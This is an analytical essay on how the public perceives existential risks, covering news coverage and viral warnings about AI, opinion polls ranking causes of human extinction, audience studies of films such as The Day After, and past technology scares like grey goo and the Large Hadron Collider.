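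Some AI researchers are sincerely concerned about extinction, but Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and reported that most were not preoccupied with apocalypse. Reporters who quote only the most alarmed experts therefore give readers a poor idea of what most researchers worry about. A researcher can have other worries and still think extinction possible, though, so the survey doesn't show that the signatories were insincere or even unusual in their beliefs.

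Defenders of the warnings also reply that most coverage of AI follows industry announcements, such as new products, so campaigners can't be controlling it. In a 2018 report, the Reuters Institute called British coverage of AI "an industry-led debate", and Allaham and colleagues mention the industry's influence as one possible reason outlets in different regions reported similar risks. But this reply does little to defend the 2023 statement, which was partly an industry announcement itself because three of its signatories ran leading AI companies.

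The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The atomic scientists of 1945 set out to frighten the public, and they were afraid themselves. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to pay for publicity, hire campaigners and collect famous signatures. A well-funded campaign can therefore be sincere and still have helped create the public's interest.

The coverage data count against the strongest version of the critics' claim. The sample of articles from 27 countries covers the 16 months before the statement and the 17 months after it, and existential risk appeared in only 7.2% of articles on harm. If campaigners were trying to take over the news about AI, they mostly failed. They may still have influenced lawmakers, who could notice a statement signed by three chief executives without widespread news coverage of existential risk.

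A better test would compare the timing of campaigns and coverage. If campaigns create the interest, coverage should rise when they spend money and fall when they stop, and readers choosing between headlines should have no special preference for extinction. The published shares combine all 34 months, so they don't show whether coverage jumped in June 2023 or how long any jump lasted. Researchers would need monthly counts of coverage, the dates of grants and campaigns, and headline trials that include stories about extinction.

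### Similar warnings with different reach

Supply alone can't easily explain why some warnings spread and others don't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared three posts by researchers who had left leading AI companies:

| Researcher | Company and date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
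| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

The wording Lichtenberg quotes from Leike's and Coxon's posts is quite different, though he calls the posts nearly identical. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon accused companies of "gambling with our lives". Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was closer in tone to Coxon's post but got about a hundredth of its views.

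Lichtenberg's first explanation is that Americans had turned against new data centres during 2026, so by September many were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it and then repeat it to others, a process that can spread true warnings as easily as false ones.

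Cascades also make the number of views a poor measure of how interested people are. Suppose that 100,000 people see a post at first, and that every viewer's sharing brings in r further viewers on average. If r is below 1, the total is:

total views = 100,000 ÷ (1 − r)

The post reaches a million people if r is 0.9 and 100 million if r is 0.999. A post that people are only 11% more likely to pass on can therefore reach a hundred times as many people, and the platform's algorithm could produce that 11% increase by showing the post to slightly more users.

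The real numbers are harder to interpret because nobody has published r for any of these posts and Lichtenberg's figures cover different lengths of time. A view usually means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so Coxon's 100 million views are good evidence of exposure but don't show how many people read what he wrote.

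## Surveys of who expects the end, a worse future, and from what cause

Pollsters ask people what they expect to happen, since clicks and views don't show it. The answers depend heavily on the question. In one survey, 19% of Britons gave human extinction at least an even chance within a century, while in another, only 3% thought humans would die out that soon.

### Who expects the end of the world

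Many earlier studies of doomsday beliefs asked little more than whether people thought the end was near. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) set out to learn what kind of end people had in mind. They used six pilot studies of 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a 25-item questionnaire covering five separate beliefs.

Their main study surveyed 1,409 Americans in mid-2025. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that after the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random. The risks were economic, environmental, geopolitical (such as nuclear war),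 societal (such as pandemics) and technological (such as unregulated AI).

Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government (StudyFinds, *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe*, 2026).

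| Belief | What it covers | How people who held it more strongly tended to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw the risk as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw the risk as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Supported extreme action less |
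| Personal control | How much influence they have over it | Accepted drastic measures more readily |
| Emotional tone | Whether the end will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk but also supported extreme action more |

People who expected a divine end may have seen little point in trying to prevent it. Those who blamed humans took present dangers more seriously, and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* adds that people who thought the end was both near and human-made supported more extreme action. People who looked forward to the end also supported more extreme action, which puzzled the researchers because such people have little reason to fight it. The result remained after the researchers accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. One possible reason is that the extreme actions included overthrowing the government, which might appeal to people who welcome upheaval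 for its own sake.

Nearly a third of the participants believed the world would end within their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so this isn't a precise national figure, but StudyFinds cites national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Nonreligious participants expected the end later than religious participants did, but were about as likely to think that humans could cause it. Older people generally believed less strongly in a coming end, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

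Only some of the third of Americans in this figure expect human extinction. Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the study, told DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end of the world", some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, the destruction of the planet, or a transformation that may lead to a utopia. Evangelical and Muslim participants tended to expect a divine end and to view it more positively, so many of them probably meant a religious apocalypse that some people survive.

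Other polls suggest how much the wording matters. In September 2025, 14% of Americans told YouGov (2025) that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation would come in their lifetime. In an older YouGov poll, 31% of Americans and nearly a quarter of Britons expected an "apocalyptic disaster" in their lifetime, according to Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime*. Only 9% of Britons told YouGov (2022) that "a human extinction event" was likely in their lifetime.

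### Why the study can't show causation

Billet and his colleagues randomly assigned each person a risk to read about, but they couldn't assign beliefs about the end of the world. People who blame humans for the coming end may differ from others in many ways. The beliefs still predicted people's answers after the researchers controlled for several of these differences, including neuroticism and political conservatism, but a trait they didn't measure could produce both the belief and the alarm.

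The influence could also run the other way. Someone who reads a lot about climate change and finds it terrifying may conclude that the world will end soon and that humans are to blame. Part of the link may also arise because the two answers overlap, as with Slovic's ratings of dread. Saying that humans will destroy the world nearly implies that nuclear war or climate change is a severe risk.

Together, the five beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. That is respectable for a survey of attitudes, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. To test causation, researchers would have to change the beliefs, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of who or what will end the world, and then measure whether support for action changed too.

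### Hearing a prophecy without believing it

Some people claimed that the Rapture, when believers are to be taken up to heaven, would happen on 23 September 2025. YouGov interviewed 1,101 Americans two to four days after that date, and 49% had heard at least a little about the claim. Of those, 5% said they had thought the Rapture would definitely or probably happen that day, and 70% said they had been certain it would not. Because the date had passed, some who had believed the claim may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

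Among adults under 30, 65% had heard of the prediction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. A prophecy can evidently reach many people who don't believe it. This fits Neil Levy's view that many people who talk about such dates are playing along.

YouGov also asked how people felt when they thought about the end of the world. Just over half (52%) said they felt neither excited nor scared. Among the rest, feeling both equally (22%) was more common than being more scared than excited (17%), as we would expect from the theory of morbid curiosity. Another 9% were more excited than scared.

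### The end of our way of life

Few surveys ask about degraded futures and extinction separately. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports one that did, conducted in early 2013 with 2,073 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. It asked how likely it was that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years, and how likely it was that "humans will be wiped out". Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (almost no chance) to 10 (practically certain), where 5 meant a chance of 5 in 10.

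The table shows the share who gave each outcome a chance of 50% or more.

| Country | Our way of life will end | Humans will be wiped out |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 53% | 24% |
| Canada | 55% | 23% |
| Britain | 51% | 19% |
| United States | 57% | 30% |
| All four | 54% | 24% |

At least 30% of the sample (54 minus 24) must have given even odds or better to the end of our way of life but not to extinction. So people who expect a ruined world probably outnumber those who expect extinction. Among the youngest respondents, born between 1978 and 1993, 28% gave extinction at least an even chance, compared with 14% of those born before 1946. The two groups gave almost the same answers about our way of life.

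"Our existing way of life" could end without the future being degraded. The way of life of 1913 had ended in all four countries by 2013, and few people would want it back. Randle and Eckersley also describe a 2005 survey of 1,000 Australians that offered a clearer choice. In it, 66% thought that the world was heading for "a bad time of crisis and trouble" in the twenty-first century, and 23% expected a new age of peace and prosperity. The survey offered no moderate scenario, and its bad scenario covered only a century, which is much shorter than a tyranny that lasts for thousands of years. Almost no surveys have measured whether people expect a permanently degraded future.

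The figures for extinction also look too high to be careful estimates. The average answer was 2.47 on the scale, or roughly a 25% chance of extinction within a century, while the median American in the study by Coleman and colleagues put it at 5%. A few very high answers raise an average more than a median, which explains some of the gap. The scale also had no "don't know" option, so some people who didn't know may have chosen the middle.

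The British figures show the same problem. In 2022, YouGov asked 1,747 Britons how long it would take for humans to die out, and let them answer that they didn't know (27%) or that humans never would (23%). Only 3% chose less than 100 years. The additional options are a more likely reason for the difference than a large rise in hope during the nine years between the two surveys, since a pandemic began in that time.

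Randle and Eckersley think the answers express general uncertainty and fear about the future more than a considered view of particular dangers. Answers to their other questions support this reading. Of the people who gave extinction at least an even chance, 58% agreed that "we are facing a final conflict between good and evil in the world", compared with 29% of everyone else. They were also more likely to agree that the future looks so grim that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love (60% against 44%).

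They weren't any keener on changing the world. In both groups, nearly four in five agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Billet and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who expected the end soon supported more extreme action, but their participants considered specific, demanding measures against a named danger. Nearly everyone can agree with a vague statement about transformation, so it leaves little room for the groups to differ.

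### Young people who think humanity is doomed

The best-known figures on pessimism among the young come from a 2021 survey by Hickman, Marks and colleagues. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 from each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the Philippines, and richer countries such as Finland and the United States. Vice (2021) reported that 56% of respondents agreed that humanity is doomed and 75% that the future is frightening.

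Ritchie points out in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* that the exact question was "Does climate change make you think that…", followed by a list of statements. A young person who agreed with one of them, "Humanity is doomed", might have expected extinction, centuries of hardship, or nothing very definite. The question also named one cause and suggested a gloomy conclusion, so the 56% can't be compared with results from polls that let people choose among causes.

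The answers seem to reflect more than a passing mood. *Hope and Fear*, a study of older adolescents in northern California, reports that 45% of respondents in the same survey said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives, and 39% were hesitant to have children because of it. However, expressing hesitancy in a questionnaire is much easier than deciding not to have children.

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Among those under 30, 61% chose nuclear war and 49% chose climate change. The young people in Hickman's survey might have given similar answers if they had been asked what nuclear weapons, rather than climate change, made them think.

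Newer surveys of young people mostly measure worry and distress about climate change, not belief that humanity is doomed. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of young American adults were worried about climate change and 38% said that their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. In Britain, *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* found that most young people's immediate personal worries were about careers and money. That survey took place at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, when jobs were unusually insecure, but the result resembles Gallup's findings for adults, who are more likely to name the cost of living than the climate as their country's main problem.

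In March 2026, 53% of British adults told YouGov that another world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 percentage points from April 2025. This is only roughly comparable with the 9% who expected an extinction event in 2022, because the questions differ and were asked four years apart. Still, many Britons apparently expect a world war that humanity would survive.

### Nine causes, rated for concern and likelihood

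In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how likely each of nine dangers was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it. The table gives the share who said at least "somewhat". A dash means YouGov's report gives no figure.

| Cause | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | – |
| Climate change | 52% | – |
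| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid | 37% | – |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth of nine for concern but only seventh for likelihood, ahead of infertility and aliens. More people thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity than thought AI was, yet fewer were concerned about an asteroid. This is the best sign in these polls that people worry about AI more than they would based on its perceived likelihood alone, as Slovic's work on dread would predict. But the questions about particular causes set no time limit. An asteroid will probably hit the Earth eventually, and a person can accept that without worrying about it.

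The gap was larger for an act of God. The share of people who thought one likely was 20 percentage points higher than the share who were concerned about it, perhaps because many in the first group expected to be saved.

People who used AI were also more concerned about it. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. These users evidently hadn't lost their fear, although Bill Joy's friend Danny Hillis expected people to get used to new technology. Age may explain some of the difference, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65, and younger people may have used AI more.

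### How the wording changes the answer

Early in the same poll, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general. When YouGov later named nuclear weapons as a possible cause, 66% were concerned. The general figure should be at least as high, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons has reason to fear extinction. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, the error that Yudkowsky's forecasters made when they judged a diplomatic crisis more probable if the scenario included a Russian invasion of Poland. A simpler reason may be that some people hadn't thought of nuclear war until YouGov mentioned it.

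The same thing seems to have happened with technology. Between February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned. "A technology" includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about any one of them. But 43% were concerned about AI in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025), and 66% about nuclear weapons in 2023. The 41% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear AI or show that this fear has fallen.

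"Concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous. A respondent may choose "very concerned" because extinction seems probable, because it would be terrible, or because the thought of it causes anxiety. Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to separate these meanings in a poll of 2,444 American adults that same April. It asked how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

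Time limits made an even larger difference to the answers about likelihood. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's question, which had no time limit, drew 44%. The two pollsters also used different answer options, but it makes sense for people to find an event more likely when it has more time to happen.

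Changing a survey's questions doesn't always change the results. YouGov had first asked about AI ending humanity in a larger poll, straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have made people more negative about AI. In the second poll, YouGov moved the question with that phrase after the ones about extinction, dropped another about AI overtaking human intelligence, and added the eight other dangers. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%.

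### Lists, single choices and blank spaces

In YouGov's 2023 poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine dangers. Rethink Priorities instead let people pick only one danger, the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. AI got 4%, the lowest of the five dangers listed, behind pandemics (8%) and asteroids.

AI fared badly partly because only first choices counted. Suppose that everybody in a country thought nuclear war the most likely cause and AI the second most likely. AI would score zero. A question that allows three choices is fairer to a danger that many people put second or third, and in YouGov's August 2025 poll of 1,128 Americans, which allowed up to three, AI reached 16%:

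| Cause | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 26% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% | 14% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 7% |
| Solar flare | 7% | 9% |
| Zombie apocalypse | 3% | 2% |
| Alien invasion | 2% | 2% |

The September figures come from the poll about the Rapture. AI fell from fifth place to seventh in six weeks, but small shifts can change the order in the middle of this list. The four-point drop is close to the most that chance would produce in samples of this size. The people polled in September had also just answered several questions about God and the Book of Revelation, which may have brought a religious apocalypse to mind.

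A limit on choices can distort comparisons between groups as well. In August, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick AI (18% against 12%), but 56% of Democrats had used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In the 2026 question about "a technology", which involved no such trade-off, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans (46% against 37%). The limit can't be the whole explanation, since the average respondent in August named only about two causes and so had a choice left.

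Open-ended questions show which threats come to mind unprompted. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the answers with an AI model and then checked its work by hand. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Only 9% mentioned AI or robots, just below natural disasters at 10%.

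The order of the top two depended on how the causes were grouped. When Elsey and Moss combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, the total was 75%, compared with 65% for all environmental dangers together.

A year earlier, 17% of Britons had picked AI from YouGov's list. Most people in Elsey and Moss's survey wrote three answers of their own, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, so we would expect every danger to score higher in Elsey and Moss's survey. Climate change did, but AI scored about half as high as in YouGov's. Elsey and Moss suggest that people either don't think of extinction by AI until they see it on a list or find it too silly to write down.

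A little evidence suggests that some people are embarrassed to admit they fear extinction. Rethink Priorities also asked Americans what share of the population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. Respondents may have been hiding their own fears, or they may have overestimated how many other people thought extinction was likely.

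### How events change the ranking

YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three causes since 2016, so its polls show how the ranking changes. In January 2022, 43% chose nuclear war and 42% climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, nuclear war rose to 61%, while every other cause stayed about the same. By 2023 it had fallen to 55%. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, a page by London CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that about two-thirds chose it in a later YouGov poll. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) dates that poll to 20 and 21 January 2025.

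The share of people who named AI as a cause also jumped. It was 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022, then reached 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's public warning. YouGov (2023) found that no other cause had risen over the 15 months from early 2022. Both jumps fit the availability heuristic, because people named the danger that had recently been in the news.

But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%, even as more of them named AI as a possible cause. In the same year, 64% wanted the government to have realistic plans for threats from AI, up from 43% in 2022. More wanted plans for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%).

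The share of Americans concerned about AI as a specific cause hasn't risen steadily either. It fell from 46% in April 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% in June 2025.

### Where AI ranked by the summer of 2026

| Poll | How people answered | Leading cause | AI's share | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated concern about each cause | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% | 46% | 5th of 9 |
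| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Rated the likelihood of each cause | Nuclear weapons, 70% | 44% | 7th of 9 |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Picked one | Nuclear war, 42% | 4% | Last of 5 |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, summer 2024 | Wrote down three | Climate change, 58% | 9% | Just below natural disasters |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Picked up to three | Nuclear war, 55% | 16% | 5th of 11 |
| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Picked up to three | Nuclear war, 51% | 12% | 7th of 11 |

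AI ranked no higher than fifth in any of these rankings, however pollsters asked the question. Nuclear war came first in all but one, and climate change usually came second when people had to choose. Human causes therefore stand out, but the top two are the familiar ones. Slovic's theory led us to expect more concern about unfamiliar dangers, but on this evidence novelty did not make AI more worrying than nuclear weapons.

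These rankings are only a rough guide to how much people fear runaway technology. "Robots or AI" covers a machine that escapes its makers' control as well as one that a terrorist directs, and a respondent who feared that an AI system would launch missiles could have chosen nuclear war. YouGov's 2022 survey also asked Britons whether technology or the environment was more likely to cause extinction, and 51% chose the environment while 27% chose technology. But YouGov gave nuclear weapons and AI as examples of technology, and climate change and asteroids as examples of environmental causes, so the answers don't separate dangers that humans create from natural ones.

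There seems to be no published ranking of causes for the period between October 2025 and August 2026. The polls from that period, such as YouGov's on "a technology" and The Argument's on AI, can't show whether AI had moved closer to nuclear war in such a ranking by the summer of 2026.

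## Audience studies of disaster films and earlier technology scares

Nuclear war leads most of those rankings, and in 1983 a television film about it drew one of the largest audiences in American history. Researchers interviewed people before and after the broadcast, and others did the same for a 2004 film about climate change. Their studies show how a widely seen film about a catastrophe affects people's concern. The records are weaker for two scares about runaway technology, one over nanomachines that copy themselves and the other over a particle collider.

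### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the farms and towns around it. About 100 million people watched, according to Overpeck's *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012). No television film had drawn a larger audience, though the final episode of the comedy series *MASH* had drawn nearly 106 million earlier that year.

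Viewers could have changed the channel, so the size of the audience is good evidence that people chose to watch. But they had been hearing about the film for weeks beforehand. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties, and conservatives called the film propaganda. One activist told the *New York Times* that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". According to Overpeck, the audience was tens of millions larger than expected, partly because of this controversy.

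In *The Day After*, radiation kills several of the main characters, but humanity doesn't go extinct. A government survives and tells farmers to scrape the contaminated soil off their fields. In the last scene, a dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house. The film has none of the rescues that Susan Sontag thought helped make disaster films bearable.

Many people expected viewers to panic. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria", some psychiatrists advised against watching alone, and a group of anti-nuclear doctors cleared their schedules for the next day. The hotlines received few calls. Parents interviewed the following night said the film had not upset their children much, though it had upset older children more than younger ones.

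Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. Their answers changed on many measures, including how salient nuclear war was to them and how likely they thought it was. They rated their chance of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one, and had less faith that they could help prevent one. Yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Battiston and colleagues found, when they offered people a real petition, that intentions are a weak guide to action.

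Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which reached nearly everyone. Other news may have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The study had no group that had missed both the publicity and the news, so it can't separate their effects.

Opinions on policy hardly changed. A George Washington University poll found the same support for a nuclear freeze before and after the film. *Time* reported another poll in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies after watching. As many as eight in ten Americans had already favoured a freeze in 1982, so there was little room for an increase. People could also agree that nuclear war would be horrible but disagree about how to prevent it. Reagan said the film showed why the country needed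 its existing policy, while freeze campaigners said it showed the opposite.

There is little evidence on how long the effects lasted. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* that the film had made nuclear weapons a major factor in how they would vote. Another said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then grown tired of it.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

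In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and a sudden ice age follows. The film opened in more than 80 countries, and Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) describe a huge media debate that began before its release.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's programme on climate change communication, ran two national surveys in the United States, one a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and the other four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film, so that he could compare them with people who had not (*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, 2004). Of those who had seen it, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of the others, according to his later article, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*.

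People who already worried about the climate may have been more likely to see the film, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Big Think gives the example of the political documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which very few Republicans went to see. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate.

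Viewers were more likely than others to believe that global warming could stop the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. This result is harder to explain by a general interest in the environment, because both ideas come straight from the plot and few people would have picked them up through such an interest.

Leiserowitz concludes that a film can change opinion "at scale". But by his own figures only about 10% of Americans saw this one in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole difference of 11 percentage points, the share of all Americans who were concerned would have risen by only about one point:

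0.10 × 11 = 1.1

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) avoided the problem of comparing viewers with other people by questioning the same viewers before and after the film. The 301 participants were recruited in a cinema foyer in Norwich. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61% didn't change their answer, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned.

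Few of these viewers came because of an interest in climate. Three-quarters said they had liked the trailer, and only 5% were interested in films about climate or the environment. If American audiences were similar, self-selection may have affected Leiserowitz's survey less than it first appears.

Concern rose, but viewers thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes (5.32 on an eight-point scale, down from 5.55). In group discussions a month later, some said the film was so exaggerated that they couldn't tell where the science ended. This supports the worry of Trippenbach and colleagues that familiar film images make a danger easier to dismiss.

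Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, and concern about terrorism, poverty and AIDS did not fall significantly. If people had a limited pool of worry, concern about these other problems should have fallen. But the study had no comparison group, and viewers answered the same questions twice in one evening, knowing that the researchers were interested in the film.

Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz counted visits to six websites about global warming and found that traffic was unusually high only from 10 days before the film's American release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites on the day of the release and missed the early visitors. In discussions in Norwich, one viewer said they had begun recycling more, another said that "the feelings fade", and a third said that a zombie film had left him wondering for a month how he would protect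 his family. Only 11 people took part, so the discussions can't show how common these reactions were.

### Dystopian fiction

News reports and surveys contain little about degraded futures, but researchers have run experiments on fiction about them. The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris searched a news database for "dystopia" and "dystopian". They found five mentions in 1985 and more than 25,000 in a single year by the late 2010s, according to their article for Good Authority. Some of the increase may come from growth in the database itself.

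Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 students. Some read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government forces children to fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. A control group read and watched nothing. Everyone rated how justified various actions against an unjust government are, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The table gives the averages across the three experiments.

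| Action | Control group | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Jones and Paris describe the effects as increases of seven or eight percentage points. These are points on the rating scale, so they don't mean that another 7% of people came to approve of rebellion. Most participants still rated rebellion far below civil disobedience.

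Scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but not about tyranny, had no significant effect, and real news of anti-government protests in Thailand didn't either. The third experiment was less conclusive than the others because the ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion, taken separately, were not significantly higher than in the control group. The story didn't reduce trust in politicians in any of the experiments.

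The participants saw people fight a tyranny, so the rebellion may have influenced them more than the ruined future did. A story in which the tyranny lasts ten thousand years and nobody resists could easily have the opposite effect. The experiments also can't show whether people prefer such futures to extinction, because the participants didn't choose the story.

Fiction about machines may have a narrower influence. Jones and Paris cite work by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who found that science fiction about killer robots doesn't affect the general public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, though it seems to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction.

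### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, introduced the public to nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and used the living world as raw material, they might turn it into "grey goo". Bill Joy's 2000 essay revived the idea, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of tiny machines. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Charles later wrote that he had never used the expression and didn't believe in the scenario.

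Drexler explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that he deliberately described the danger because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the risks. He hadn't expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of the subject, and he regretted the catchy name. He thought the danger would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

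By then Drexler no longer considered grey goo a serious prospect. He and Chris Phoenix argued that a desktop factory could make the same products more simply and efficiently without copying itself, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. According to University of Toronto Magazine, they also argued that natural materials vary too much for one machine to consume them all. Drexler still held that the laws of physics allow grey goo, so the magazine goes a little too far in saying that he consigned it to myth. But he called it "an obsolete distraction" from what people might deliberately do with the technology, such as building new weapons.

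The fear wasn't tied to a date that could pass without incident. It seems to have faded as the machines failed to appear and "nanotechnology" came to mean many unrelated kinds of research. Scientists in those fields also had a reason to play it down, because they didn't want the public to associate their work with it. It's unclear how many people were ever afraid, since a thriller and some headlines show that people were exposed to the idea, not that it worried them.

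### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring on the border of France and Switzerland, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Either would be a runaway technology, since nobody could stop it after the first accident.

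CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, commissioned a safety review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, but they didn't rely on this, because nobody had observed the process. Their main argument was that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider produces. To estimate how many have done so, we can multiply the number that hit each square centimetre per second by the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds:

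(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the Large Hadron Collider's two main detectors over their working lives, or 2 × 10¹⁷ in total. Since the Earth formed, cosmic rays have struck it with at least as much energy about 3.5 × 10²² times, which is about 175,000 times as many collisions. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of more than 100,000 complete collider programmes.

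A good objection to this argument is that a cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so anything it creates flies on at great speed and might pass through the Earth before doing any damage. The collider's beams meet head-on, so their products could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that most black holes made this way would carry an electric charge, and the Earth or the Sun would stop those even at high speed. Neutral ones might pass through both, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. The survival of these stars is better evidence that the collisions are safe than the Earth's survival is, because people would be around to notice if the stars were missing.

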